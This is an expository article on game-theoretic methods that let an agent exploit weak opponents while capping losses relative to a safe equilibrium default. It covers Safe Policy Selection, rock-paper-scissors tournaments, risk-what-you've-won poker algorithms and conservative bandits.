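# Funding departures from a safe default only out of accumulated surplus

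## The rule and the account behind it

A player in a repeated game often has one strategy that secures a known average result whatever the opponent does. If the opponent looks weak, another strategy would probably do better, but it would also expose the player to losses that the secure strategy rules out. In one family of methods from game theory and machine learning, the player starts with the secure strategy, its safe default, and keeps a running account of how its results compare with the level the default guarantees. It may depart from the default only to the extent that the account could cover the worst outcome. Researchers have developed versions of this rule for poker programs, for testing new web content, and for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error in an unfamiliar environment.

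Rock-paper-scissors shows the difficulty. If the loser of each round pays the winner one unit and no one pays for a tie, a player who picks each move with probability one third will break even on average against anybody. Against an opponent who has played Rock a hundred times in a row, Paper would earn one unit a round for as long as the habit lasts. But it would lose one unit a round if the opponent switched to Scissors, as someone laying a trap would. Programs that act on a single best guess about the opponent's strategy have beaten weak players at limit Texas hold 'em, a form of poker. However, Ganzfried and Sun (2016) point out that such a guess will almost never match the opponent's strategy exactly, and that play based on a wrong model could do badly.

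McCracken and Bowling (2004) gave the account an early, explicit form in *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games*. They had in mind opponents that nobody can model well, such as those who are modelling the player in turn. Their example of what goes wrong is fictitious play, which counts the opponent's past moves and makes the best reply to those frequencies. An opponent who knows the method can predict each reply and beat it repeatedly.

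### Games, values and exploitability

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player wins the other loses. A mixed strategy is a set of probabilities over the available moves, and $u(\sigma,\tau)$ stands for the average payoff to the first player when that player uses mixed strategy $\sigma$ and the opponent uses $\tau$. John von Neumann's minimax theorem establishes that

$$\max_{\sigma}\min_{\tau}u(\sigma,\tau)=\min_{\tau}\max_{\sigma}u(\sigma,\tau)=v.$$

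The left side is the best average payoff the player can secure against the opponent's most harmful reply. The right side is the lowest average payoff the opponent can hold the player to. Both sides equal $v$, the value of the game. A strategy that secures $v$ is an equilibrium strategy, and when both players use one, neither gains by changing alone. In rock-paper-scissors the value is 0, and playing each move with equal probability secures it.

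The exploitability of a strategy is the amount by which its worst-case payoff falls short of the game's value. Jeary and Turrini (2023) write it as $\mathrm{expl}(\sigma)=v-\min_{\tau}u(\sigma,\tau)$ in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*. An equilibrium strategy has exploitability zero. In Rock Paper Scissors, a player who chooses Paper outright with probability $\lambda$ and otherwise uses the equal mix gains $\lambda$ on average against Rock, breaks even against Paper and loses $\lambda$ against Scissors, so the exploitability is $\lambda$.

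It may also gain very little. *Best of Both Worlds* (Müller, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) compares equilibrium play with the other standard approach, minimising regret. Regret is how far the agent's total reward falls short of a chosen comparator's, most often that of the best fixed action or strategy in hindsight. In symmetric games, where the two players have the same moves and prospects, the equilibrium player never loses on average but may win nothing from an opponent who plays badly. A good regret minimiser can win an amount proportional to the number of rounds $T$ from such an opponent, but risks losing an amount of order $\sqrt{T}$ to a strong one. Over 10,000 rounds $\sqrt{T}$ is 100, so the possible loss is significant. The account limits this loss by capping the baseline regret, which is regret with the safe default as the comparator.

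All of this also applies without an opponent. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) describes a multi-armed bandit, in which an agent chooses one of several actions ("arms") in each round and sees only the reward of the arm it chose. Regret is the total reward the best single arm would have given, minus what the agent collected. The agent is learning only if regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. The safe default is an arm already in use whose average reward is well known, and that average corresponds to the value of a game.

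### The account

The guaranteed value per round is $v$, and the budget at the start of round $t$ is $B_t$. A policy's worst-case loss is the most it can lose per round relative to $v$. For a strategy in a game, this is its exploitability. The procedure has three steps.

1. Set $B_1=s$, where the seed $s\ge 0$ is an amount the agent may lose before it has earned anything.
2. In round $t$, choose any policy whose worst-case cost is at most $B_t$.
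3. Afterwards set $B_{t+1}=B_t+(u_t-v)+a_t$, where $u_t$ is the payoff and $a_t\ge 0$ is an allowance, an amount that the rule grants whether or not the agent earned it.

The default has a worst-case loss of zero, so step 2 always leaves at least one choice. In McCracken and Bowling's version, $u_t$ is the average payoff of the agent's mixed strategy against the opponent's actual move, so lucky draws do not add to the account. An agent that does not know its payoffs uses a cautious lower estimate instead.

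The proof takes a few lines. The budget is not negative at the start. If $B_t\ge 0$, step 2 means that the agent can fall short of the guaranteed value by at most $B_t$ in that round, so $u_t-v\ge -B_t$. Substituting this into step 3 gives $B_{t+1}\ge a_t\ge 0$, and the budget therefore never drops below zero. Adding up step 3 over $T$ rounds gives

$$0\le B_{T+1}=s+\sum_{t=1}^{T}(u_t-v)+\sum_{t=1}^{T}a_t,$$

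and hence

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}u_t\ \ge\ Tv-s-\sum_{t=1}^{T}a_t.$$

The agent's total is at least the guaranteed total minus the seed and the allowances. The argument works for every $T$, so the guarantee is uniform in time, meaning that it holds after each round and the agent need not know how long the game will last. A looser cap in step 2 would break this guarantee, because a policy whose worst-case cost even slightly exceeded $B_t$ could push the budget below zero in a single round if the allowance did not cover the excess.

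McCracken and Bowling proved their version by considering an opponent who inflicts the full permitted loss every time. The step-by-step argument also covers an opponent who is harmless for a thousand rounds and then attacks, because the agent can then lose only what is in the account.

The agent must know a default and what it secures, which is hard in large games. Heads-up no-limit Texas hold 'em has about $10^{161}$ decision points, and programs for it rely on approximate equilibria. Jeary and Turrini address this by replacing the value of the game with the worst-case payoff of whatever strategy the agent has, which lowers the floor but leaves the bookkeeping unchanged. Each round must also start afresh. McCracken and Bowling warn that their guarantee no longer holds once an action has effects beyond its immediate payoff, such as moving the agent into a different state.

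### Five rounds

Suppose an agent plays rock-paper-scissors with a starting budget of 0.10 units and an allowance of 0.02 units a round. It suspects its opponent favors Rock, so it plays Paper with some probability and otherwise picks among the three moves with equal probability. It stakes its whole budget every round. Payoffs are averages over the agent's own random choice.

| Round | Budget before | Worst-case cost taken | Opponent's move | Payoff minus value | Allowance | Budget after |
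|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | Rock | +0.10 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.22 | Rock | +0.22 | 0.02 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.46 | Scissors | −0.46 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.02 | Rock | +0.02 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.06 | Paper | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

The agent finishes 0.12 units down. This is within the permitted loss of 0.20, which is the seed plus five allowances, but the equal mix would have broken even and playing Paper throughout would have won two units. The guarantee limits the agent's total loss but does not ensure a profit.

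The rule looks better at the extremes. Against five Scissors in a row, an agent that always played Paper would lose five units, while the agent with the account would lose 0.18. Against five Rocks, the budget roughly doubles each round until it is large enough for the agent to play Paper outright. The agent wins 2.72 of a possible five units and misses the other 2.28 because its budget started small.

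### Three sources of budget

At the start of round 3 the agent held 0.46 units: 0.10 from the seed, 0.04 from allowances and 0.32 from gains above the guaranteed value. Only the 0.32 is surplus, meaning cumulative gain after subtracting losses from earlier departures. Had the agent risked only its surplus in round 3, its loss from the Scissors would have been 0.32, leaving it exactly level with the safe default. Instead it lost 0.46, and the extra 0.14 came from the seed and allowances.

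A budget made only of surplus gives the strongest guarantee. Jeary and Turrini describe poker algorithms by Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm in which the budget starts at zero and grows only when the opponent makes a gift, a move that gives an equilibrium player more than the value of the game. The agent then never falls below the guaranteed total on average, but it may never depart from the safe default. In rock-paper-scissors, playing the three moves with equal probability earns an average of exactly zero against every move, so a budget with no starting balance and no allowance stays empty forever, even against an opponent who always plays Rock.

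A seed lets the agent get out of this position by risking a fixed amount. Müller and colleagues designed an algorithm that loses at most one unit in expectation relative to the safe strategy, however long the game lasts. Against a fixed opponent whom the available moves can exploit, its gains grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The algorithm requires a safe strategy that gives every available move a nonzero probability.

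Allowances are less conspicuous, and much of the work that speaks of "building a budget" depends on them. Wu and colleagues require the agent's total to stay above a fraction $1-\alpha$ of what the default arm would have paid. If the default pays $\mu_0$ on average and the arm chosen in round $s$ pays $\mu_{I_s}$, their budget after $t$ rounds is

$$\sum_{s=1}^{t}\mu_{I_s}-(1-\alpha)t\mu_0=\sum_{s=1}^{t}(\mu_{I_s}-\mu_0)+\alpha\mu_0 t.$$

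The right-hand side is the account of step 3 with no seed and an allowance of $\alpha\mu_0$ per round. Suppose the default yields 0.5 per round and $\alpha$ is 10%. A hundred rounds on the default raise the budget to 5 units, even though the agent has earned no more than the default. It can then play an arm that yields nothing for eleven rounds. By the end it has 50 units, where the default would have earned 55.5, and it has never broken the rule.

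*Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) explains that a round on the default adds its full reward to one side of the constraint and only the fraction $1-\alpha$ of it to the other. A companion paper on bandits, *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020), reports that existing algorithms often stay on the default for a very long time before they explore at all. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2023) says that the "vast majority" of work on conservative exploration relies on playing the default early to build up a budget. This budget allows the agent to earn less than the default in later rounds.

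Some allowances expire if they are not used. Li and colleagues impose their constraint on every episode separately, so surplus from one episode cannot be used in another. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, likewise give a poker agent a fixed limit on the exploitability of each strategy it plays, so its average result per hand can fall below the value by at most that limit. The limit does not shrink when the agent loses, so at 0.1 units a hand, an opponent who always finds the best reply could take 100 units over a thousand hands. An account with a seed of 0.1 and no allowances would stop the losses at 0.1.

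### Which departure to make

The account does not help the agent choose among the policies its budget allows. Suppose the budget in rock-paper-scissors is 0.10 and the opponent always plays Rock. The rule permits each of the following three policies, because each has a worst-case expected loss of 0.10 a round. Playing Paper with probability 0.10 and the equal mix otherwise earns an average of 0.10 a round. Starting from the equal mix and moving 0.10 of probability from Scissors to Paper earns 0.20. An agent with a bad model of the opponent might instead play Scissors with probability 0.10 and the equal mix otherwise, which loses 0.10.

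Guo (2026), in *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring*, proved that in games with a fixed limit per strategy, the floor holds whatever data or model the agent uses to choose among candidate strategies, as long as every candidate respects the limit. The guarantee holds even if the model is wrong, so it is not evidence that the model is good. Guo's agent also uses part of its limit to gather information. In poker, a player who folds keeps their cards hidden, so the agent sometimes plays to bring a hand to showdown, where the cards are revealed.

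In McCracken and Bowling's algorithm, an opponent model scores every strategy the rule allows, and the agent plays the one with the highest score. They noted that the agent can win only if its model already works well, in which case it has little need of protection. They answered that the rule serves as insurance. It may slightly reduce the agent's payoff when the model is right, but it prevents large losses when the model is wrong, and an agent seldom knows beforehand which kind of opponent it will meet.

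## Rock-paper-scissors programs with a loss allowance (2004)

McCracken and Bowling called their version of the account Safe Policy Selection (SPS). SPS wraps around any existing opponent model and limits how far the agent may act on it in each round. This design let McCracken and Bowling test the rule on two dozen programs that other people had written.

### The algorithm

SPS chooses from a set called SAFE(ε), which contains every strategy with a worst-case cost of at most ε:

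$$\mathrm{SAFE}(\varepsilon)=\{\sigma:\ u(\sigma,a)\ \ge\ v-\varepsilon\ \text{ for every opponent move } a\}.$$

SAFE(0) contains only the strategies that secure the value of the game. SAFE(ε) grows with ε and contains every strategy once ε reaches β, the gap between the value and the lowest payoff. In rock-paper-scissors, the value is 0 and the lowest payoff is −1, so β = 1.

The programmer also fixes a schedule of positive amounts $f(1), f(2), \dots$ in advance. SPS starts with $\varepsilon_1=f(1)$ and repeats four steps.

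1. Choose the strategy in SAFE($\varepsilon_t$) that the opponent model rates highest.
2. Draw a move from that strategy and play it.
3. Update the model with the opponent's move $a_t$.
4. Set $\varepsilon_{t+1}=\varepsilon_t+f(t+1)+u(\sigma_t,a_t)-v$.

Here ε is the budget, $f(1)$ is the seed, and the later values of $f$ are allowances. McCracken and Bowling required only that the average of $f(1),\dots,f(T)$ shrink to zero as $T$ grows. They chose $f(t)=\beta/t$ after informal experiments in which slower schedules left the agent more exploitable in the short run.

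With this schedule the first budget is β, so in the first round the agent can play any strategy and risk the largest loss the game allows, even though it has not yet seen its opponent move.

The programs in the experiment recommended a single move each round and did not rate whole strategies. McCracken and Bowling therefore used linear programming to find the strategy in SAFE(ε) that gives the recommended move the highest probability. Suppose a program expects Rock and recommends Paper. For a budget ε of up to 1/3, the solution is to play Paper with probability 1/3 + ε, Rock with probability 1/3 and Scissors with probability 1/3 − ε. This earns 2ε if the opponent plays Rock and loses ε otherwise.

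Suppose the program recommends Paper three times, and the opponent plays Scissors twice and then Rock. In round 1 the agent has a budget of 1, so it plays Paper with certainty and loses 1. It then receives an allowance of 1/2, which is its whole budget for round 2. In that round it plays Paper with probability 3/4 and Rock with probability 1/4, loses 1/2 on average, and receives an allowance of 1/3. In round 3 it plays Paper with probability 2/3 and gains 2/3 on average. With the next allowance of 1/4, its budget is 1/3 + 2/3 + 1/4 = 1.25, so it can again play any move with certainty.

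Recovery takes longer late in a match. An agent that has lost its full budget in every round up to the 1,000th has 0.001 units to risk, and it needs six correct predictions in a row to regain complete freedom. A program that predicts correctly 40% of the time would need about 400 rounds on average to get such a run.

### The limit on losses

As with any version of the account, the agent can lose no more than the seed and the allowances it has received so far. In SPS these are the first $T$ amounts in the schedule, so whatever the opponent does,

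$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(v-u(\sigma_t,a_t)\bigr)\ \le\ \sum_{t=1}^{T}f(t).$$

The published proof reaches the same sum by considering only an opponent who inflicts the full loss in every round. On the web page for the paper, McCracken and Bowling later described this proof as technically correct but dependent on a step "not at all self-evident", and mentioned a far more direct proof. They did not identify the step there, but it is probably the assumption that such an opponent is the worst one, which the general argument does not need.

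With β = 1, the loss limit after 1,000 games is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/1000, or about 7.5 units, and after a million games it is about 14.4. The theorem states that the average loss per game goes to zero, but under this schedule the total has no upper bound. The schedule $f(t)=\beta/t^2$ also meets McCracken and Bowling's conditions and would cap the total loss at about 1.64β, but it would leave the agent with even less to restart from after a long losing run.

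The limit applies to payoffs averaged over the agent's own random draws. The actual score of a player using the equal mix has a standard deviation of about 26 units over 1,000 games, so a single match can end well below −7.5 through bad luck alone.

### The tournament

The opponents came from the First International RoShamBo Programming Competition, which Darse Billings described in a journal article ("RoShamBo" is another name for rock-paper-scissors). Matches lasted 1,000 games. Each program had access to the full history of the match but no other information about which opponent it was facing. The winner, Dan Egnor's Iocaine Powder, uses a set of predictors based on move frequencies and on matching recent play with earlier play. It builds several strategies from each predictor, including some designed to beat an opponent that predicts Iocaine Powder's moves, and plays whichever strategy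 has been most successful so far. Researchers still use these programs as a test population. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026), for example, uses them to test a method in which language models write game-playing programs.

McCracken and Bowling used 24 of the opponent-modelling programs and one player that moved at random. They first ran 50 round-robin tournaments with every program in its original form. Then, for each of the 24, they ran a set of tournaments in which that program used SPS and the rest were unchanged. A program's score is its total over 24 matches, averaged over 50 tournaments. The random player, whose expected score is zero, averaged −36, which gives some idea of the noise.

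Fifteen of the 24 programs scored significantly higher with SPS, at 99% confidence. Four scored lower, none of them significantly. Five programs had negative scores without SPS, but all 24 had positive scores with it. The loss limit alone did not ensure positive scores, since it allows a loss of about 180 units over 24 matches. The programs also had to keep winning against the opponents they could already beat.

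The table shows selected scores. Its last column gives results for Hedge, a regret-minimising algorithm that McCracken and Bowling tested as an alternative to SPS.

| Program | Original rank | Original score | With SPS | With Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iocaine Powder | 1 | 4,123 | 4,116 | 3,932 |
| ACT-R Lag2 | 7 | 1,790 | 1,784 | 1,373 |
| RussRocker4 | 11 | 1,583 | 2,731 | 2,424 |
| Marble | 15 | 808 | 2,090 | 1,443 |
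| Inocencio | 23 | −3,546 | 1,177 | 1,148 |
| Knucklehead | 24 | −5,810 | 154 | −550 |
| Peterbot | 25 | −19,674 | 101 | −1,309 |

### Why weak programs gained most

SPS helps mainly in matches that a program would otherwise lose, and weak programs had more such matches and lost them by larger margins. With SPS, the average result of RussRocker4, a middling program, went from −519 to −14 against Iocaine Powder and from −530 to −6 against the runner-up, Phasenbott. Its wins over weak programs barely changed. For example, it won 992 units from Peterbot both with and without SPS.

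Peterbot lost about 820 units per match in its original form. It switches to whichever of its fixed set of policies is currently the most profitable, and other programs could evidently predict the switches. Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023), in *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, trained neural networks to predict each program's next move, and the one for Peterbot was right 94% of the time. With SPS, Peterbot's losses soon used up its budget and forced it to play almost at random, which no opponent can predict.

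Iocaine Powder had almost nothing to gain from SPS. When Lanctot and colleagues matched it against a population of 43 programs, its worst average result was a loss of 5 units in 1,000 games, less than the 7.5 that SPS permits.

The ranks somewhat overstate the improvement. Peterbot rose from 25th to 15th with a score of only 101, while Knucklehead reached 20th with 154. Most of the average programs had been beating Peterbot by large margins, and their totals fell when those wins stopped.

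On average, the protection lowered results only slightly. In matches a program was already winning, SPS reduced its result by about 4.5 units. In matches it had been losing, the average result with SPS was −3.7, better than the −7.5 that a perfect adversary could have forced.

There were two large exceptions, both against Peterbot. Knucklehead's average win over it fell from 803 to 279, and ACT-R Lag2's fell from 397 to 196. McCracken and Bowling explained that even a slight change in play can trigger a different style of play in an opponent. This can also help. Peterbot's own result against Inocencio rose from −794 to +228 when it used SPS, far more than the limit on losses could explain. There is no theorem that an agent using SPS will do as well as its opponent model would alone.

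Hedge does have such a theorem. In each round it follows either the random player or the opponent model, shifting probability towards whichever has earned more. For payoffs between 0 and 1, its expected shortfall against the better of the two is at most $\sqrt{2T\ln 2}$, or about 37 units over 1,000 games. Payoffs in rock-paper-scissors span twice that range, which doubles the figure to about 74. SPS therefore guarantees a much smaller shortfall against the safe default, but has no guarantee against the model.

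SPS did better than Hedge in the tournaments. Hedge significantly raised the scores of 12 programs but significantly lowered those of five of the stronger ones. SPS scored significantly higher than Hedge for 16 programs and lower for one. This may be partly because Hedge can only mix its two options. For the same worst-case loss, such a mixture gains half as much against Rock as the strategies SPS finds when its loss allowance is small.

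### Matches that end

McCracken and Bowling's proof limits the loss after any number of rounds, although Jeary and Turrini object that it shows safety only for infinitely long play, and call this the "key theoretical drawback" for anyone interested in finite matches. The limit still allows an agent's total to fall below the guaranteed one, and in a short match the difference is large. An agent can lose 2.9 units in its first ten games, or 0.29 per game.

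High stakes make the problem worse, because the allowances grow with β. *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) studies heads-up limit Texas hold 'em, which has four betting rounds with up to four raises in each. A player can therefore lose at least 16 small bets in a hand, where a small bet is the fixed stake of the early rounds. Over 1,000 hands, SPS would permit a loss of about 120 small bets, or 0.12 per hand. The paper's example of one typical player being stronger than another is an advantage of 0.01 small bets per hand. Later poker algorithms drop the allowance and let the agent risk only what it has already gained from the opponent's mistakes.

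SPS also does not protect earlier winnings. *Balancing Safety and Exploitability in Opponent Modeling* (Wang, Boularias and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment with an opponent who played Rock 80% of the time for 1,000 rounds, then switched to Scissors 80% of the time. Playing Paper earns 0.7 units a round in the first phase and loses 0.7 a round in the second. An agent using SPS with a model that never noticed the switch could keep losing for about another thousand rounds before the rule stopped it.

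Wang and colleagues' agent needs no budget. It keeps the set of all opponent strategies that fit the observed moves well enough, and plays whatever does best against the most harmful member of that set. If the opponent's strategy is fixed, the agent's expected payoff is at least the guaranteed value with high probability. The agent can therefore exploit a weak opponent without first winning anything, but the guarantee fails if the opponent changes strategy. They added a statistical test for such changes, which made the agent recover faster after the switch to Scissors but cannot win back what it loses before the test detects the change.

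The remaining obstacle was computing the best strategy in SAFE(ε). A small linear program does this for rock-paper-scissors. For larger games, McCracken and Bowling suggested searching a reduced list of strategies, and warned that the long-term guarantee fails if the list includes a strategy outside SAFE(ε). Johanson and colleagues judged the method infeasible even for moderately sized games. They instead proposed the restricted Nash response, which is found by assuming that the opponent follows the model with probability $p$ and otherwise plays as well as possible, then solving the resulting game. They proved that for any $p$ above zero the solution is also a best reply to the model within SAFE(ε) for some ε. They solved a simplified version of hold 'em with about 6.45 billion states in less than a day. However, the designer chooses $p$ and learns ε only afterwards, so an agent whose budget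 changes every round would need a set of these strategies, with the exploitability of each computed in advance.

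## Poker and the opponent's mistakes: risking only what has been won

Ganzfried and Sandholm's poker algorithms keep a running account, as Safe Policy Selection does, but without its seed and allowances, so the agent can risk only the surplus it has won from the opponent's mistakes.

In *Game Theory-Based Opponent Modeling in Large Imperfect-Information Games* (2011), Ganzfried and Sandholm described a poker program that starts from a precomputed equilibrium strategy, adjusts its model of the opponent as it observes how often the opponent takes each action, and plays the best reply to that model. The program had no set limit on its losses. Jeary and Turrini report that Ganzfried and Sandholm conjectured in the same paper that no algorithm could exploit an opponent without risking the value of the game. In *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (2015), Ganzfried and Sandholm disproved the conjecture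 for games in which the opponent can make a certain kind of mistake.

### Gifts

An agent with an empty budget has to play an equilibrium strategy, so it can start building a surplus only from the opponent's gifts. As Jeary and Turrini restate it, safe exploitation is possible when the agent has some equilibrium strategy to which the opponent's strategy is not a best response. Against a best response, an equilibrium player earns exactly the game's value, $v$, so any play that is worse for the opponent is a gift.

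Ordinary rock-paper-scissors has no gifts. Müller and colleagues note that the same is true of any symmetric zero-sum game with an equilibrium strategy that gives every move a positive probability. By symmetry, that strategy is also an equilibrium strategy for the opponent. When both players use it, the agent averages exactly $v$. No opponent move can give the agent less than $v$, so none can give it more, because the average would then exceed $v$.

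Poker does have gifts, and the smallest standard example is Kuhn poker. The deck is a King, a Queen and a Jack. Each player antes one unit and receives one card. Player 1 checks or bets one unit. After a bet, player 2 calls or folds. After a check, player 2 checks or bets one unit, and if player 2 bets, player 1 calls or folds. The higher card wins at showdown. The game's value to player 1 is −1/18 per hand, because player 2 has the advantage of acting second.

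Player 1 has a family of equilibrium strategies. *Kuhn Poker with Cheating and Its Detection* (2020) describes them with a number $a$ between 0 and 1/3. Player 1 bets a Jack with probability $a$, bets a King with probability $3a$, and always checks a Queen. The value of $a$ determines which of player 2's mistakes count as gifts.

Suppose player 2 bets a Queen after player 1 checks. Player 1 folds a Jack, which would have lost one unit at showdown anyway, and calls with a King, winning two units instead of one. Player 1 therefore gains from the mistake only after checking a King. With $a=0$ player 1 checks every King, and since the deal of King against Queen occurs one time in six, the mistake is worth 1/6 of a unit per hand to player 1. With $a=1/3$ player 1 bets every King and gains nothing from the mistake.

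Now suppose player 2 folds a King to a bet. With $a=0$ player 1 never bets, so the mistake never happens. With $a=1/3$ player 1 bluffs with a third of its Jacks, and each fold turns a loss of two units into a win of one. Player 1 therefore gains $\tfrac16\cdot\tfrac13\cdot 3=\tfrac16$ per hand. Setting $a=1/6$ would collect half of each gift. An agent with no budget can thus still do some exploiting by choosing the equilibrium strategy that collects the most from the mistakes it expects.

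### Lucky winnings

Risk What You've Won (RWYW) is unsafe, even though the agent never stakes more than its current surplus. The rule takes the obvious approach of counting whatever the agent has actually won as surplus.

Take two rounds of ordinary rock-paper-scissors. The agent plays the equal mix in the first round and wins one unit with probability 1/3. It then has one unit to risk, so it follows its opponent model and plays a single move with certainty. An opponent who knows the algorithm foresees the move and wins the unit back, leaving the agent at zero. If the first round was a tie, the agent has nothing to risk, plays the equal mix again and averages zero. If it lost the first round, it also plays the equal mix and averages −1 in total. The expected total is

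$$\tfrac13\cdot 0+\tfrac13\cdot 0+\tfrac13\cdot(-1)=-\tfrac13.$$

Under the equal mix, gains and losses from luck cancel out on average. Under RWYW, the opponent can win back the agent's lucky gains, while the agent's unlucky losses remain. The opponent can do this every time the agent's total reaches one unit, so the expected loss grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. After 1,000 rounds it is about 20 units, whereas the safe default would have broken even.

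### Counting expected gains

The corrected rule, Risk What You've Won in Expectation (RWYWE), is Safe Policy Selection with every $f(t)$ set to zero. The budget starts at $B_1=0$, and after each round $B_{t+1}=B_t+u(\sigma_t,a_t)-v$. In the two-round example, the equal mix has an expected payoff of zero against whatever the opponent played, so a lucky win adds nothing to the budget and the agent stays with its default.

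To show the agent risking some of its winnings under the rule, we add a fourth move for the opponent, T, which is bad for the opponent whatever the agent does. The table shows the agent's payoffs.

| Agent's move | Against Rock | Against Paper | Against Scissors | Against T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | +1 | +4 |
| Paper | +1 | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Scissors | −1 | +1 | 0 | +1 |

The game's value is still zero, because a sensible opponent never plays T. Against T, the equal mix earns (4 + 1 + 1)/3 = 2 on average, so one T puts 2 units in the budget, whether the agent actually won 4 or 1. Rock loses at most 1 unit per round, so the agent can then play it for two rounds. If the opponent plays Paper both times, the budget falls from 2 to 1 to 0, and the agent returns to the equal mix with an expected total of 0. If the opponent plays Scissors both times, the budget grows to 4.

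An opponent might play T deliberately, as bait. The opponent loses 2 units on average by doing so and can win back at most 2, so they gain nothing from it.

The agent can still do worse than its default. Against T, Paper, Paper, an agent that kept to the equal mix would have ended with 2 units on average, while the RWYWE agent ends with 0, so its baseline regret is 2. The rule protects the guaranteed value, but it lets the agent risk winnings that the default would have kept. A stricter rule could count only what the agent earned beyond the default's average against the same moves, but then T would add nothing to the surplus and the agent would never depart from the default.

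Among rules that choose each strategy from the opponent's past moves alone, no safe rule can be looser than this one. Suppose such a rule ever plays a strategy whose worst-case expected payoff is more than $B_t$ below $v$. An opponent can make the moves that lead to that round and then choose the most harmful reply, which puts the agent's expected total below the guaranteed one. If the opponent plays its own equilibrium strategy from then on, the agent can expect at most $v$ a round and never recovers. The safe rules of this type are therefore exactly those that keep every strategy's worst-case expected payoff within $B_t$ of $v$.

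An agent that also looks at its own random draws has a little more freedom. After one T, it could play only Rock for four rounds if it had drawn Rock, and for one round otherwise. The first case exceeds the budget of 2, but the average number of rounds at risk is still two, and safety depends only on the average. RWYW fails because it lets the agent take extra risk after lucky rounds without reducing it after unlucky ones.

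### Spending at once or saving up

RWYWE risks whatever budget it has, however small. Ganzfried and Sandholm also proposed two algorithms that save up their budget first. Best Equilibrium and Full Exploitation When Possible (BEFEWP) plays the equilibrium strategy that does best against its model of the opponent until the budget covers the full amount a best response to the model would risk, then plays that best response. Best Equilibrium Followed by Full Exploitation (BEFFE) waits longer, until the budget could cover a best response in every remaining round. If a best response risks one unit a round and the agent has 20 units, BEFFE switches to best responses when 20 rounds remain.

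After the gift of 2 units above, RWYWE and BEFEWP behave alike, since both have enough budget to play a pure move at once. They differ when gifts are small. Suppose T gave the agent only 0.25 whatever the agent played, and the opponent played T once and Rock ever after. With a budget of 0.25, an RWYWE agent that correctly expects Rock moves 0.25 of probability from Scissors to Paper and earns 0.5. Its budget is now 0.75, so it can play Paper with probability 0.875 and Rock otherwise. That earns 0.875 and brings the budget to 1.625, enough to play Paper every time for as long as the opponent sticks to Rock. BEFEWP needs a full unit before it departs from the equal mix. Reaching that would take three more Ts, and the opponent plays only Rock, so BEFEWP plays the equal mix forever.

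Saving gifts makes more sense when the opponent model starts out poor and improves with data. An RWYWE agent may lose its first gifts on bad guesses, while BEFEWP would keep them until the model had more data. BEFEWP also needs less computation. Jeary and Turrini point out that an ordinary best response is much easier to compute than the best strategy within a given limit on exploitability, which RWYWE must compute every round.

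None of these algorithms guarantees a profit. Müller and colleagues observe that Ganzfried and Sandholm gave no theoretical guarantee on how much their agents would win from a weak opponent. Such a guarantee would have to depend on how often the opponent gives gifts, and some very weak opponents, such as the player who always chooses Rock, give none.

### Cards that stay hidden

In rock-paper-scissors the agent sees the opponent's whole move. In poker, a strategy specifies what to do with every card the opponent might hold, but one hand reveals only what the opponent did with one of them. The agent cannot compute $u(\sigma_t,a_t)$ without knowing what the opponent would have done with the others.

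To measure its surplus, the agent assumes the worst about everything it did not see. In the version that Jeary and Turrini give, the opponent's cards become known after each hand. The agent then considers every strategy that takes the observed actions with the observed cards, and finds the one that would have given the agent the lowest average payoff. It adds that payoff, minus the guaranteed value, to its surplus.

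To see why this is safe, suppose that before each hand the opponent draws a complete plan for what to do with every card. The plan the opponent actually drew is one of those that fit the observations. The credit based on the worst of these plans for the agent therefore never exceeds the credit based on the real one, so on average the account cannot exceed the agent's true expected gain.

If the opponent's card stays hidden, the same argument works with a longer list of candidates. The agent considers each card the opponent could have held, finds the worst plan that takes the observed actions with that card, and uses the worst of these plans.

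Because of this caution, the account can grow much more slowly than player 1's true gain. Suppose player 1 in Kuhn poker uses the equilibrium strategy with $a=0$, and player 2 plays perfectly except for always betting a Queen after a check. The mistake is worth 1/6 of a unit per hand to player 1. When player 1 sees the Queen, the least favorable plan that fits what it saw is to bet Queens and play perfectly otherwise, so the credit is the full 1/6. But player 2 holds a Queen in only a third of hands, and player 1 sees no sign of the mistake in the others. If the cards are always shown, the account grows by 1/18 per hand on average, a third of the true gain.

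The surplus grows even more slowly when cards stay hidden after a fold. If the agent, as player 1, holds a Jack and folds to the bet, it must credit itself with nothing, because player 2 might have had a King, with which betting is correct. The agent sees the Queen only when it holds the King and calls. Its average credit falls to 1/36, a sixth of the true gain.

### When the default is only approximate

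The approximate equilibria used in full-scale poker usually come from solving a simplified game that merges similar hands or bet sizes. The solution is somewhat exploitable when translated back to the full game, so it cannot guarantee $v$.

Jeary and Turrini call an agent prime-safe if it protects the lower level $v'$, the worst-case payoff of its own default. Their algorithms EEFEWP, EEFFE and PRWYWE adapt BEFEWP, BEFFE and RWYWE respectively. The first two use the approximate strategy where the originals would pick the best of several equilibria, since the agent may have computed only one.

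In terms of the general account, this change brings back the seed and the allowance. Because

$$u(\sigma_t,a_t)-v'=\bigl(u(\sigma_t,a_t)-v\bigr)+(v-v'),$$

the agent receives an extra $v-v'$ every round, which is exactly the exploitability of its default. It also has that amount available at the start. An agent with a bad default therefore gets a large allowance. Its budget can grow against an opponent who makes no mistakes whatever, simply because that opponent is not playing the one strategy that would punish the default most.

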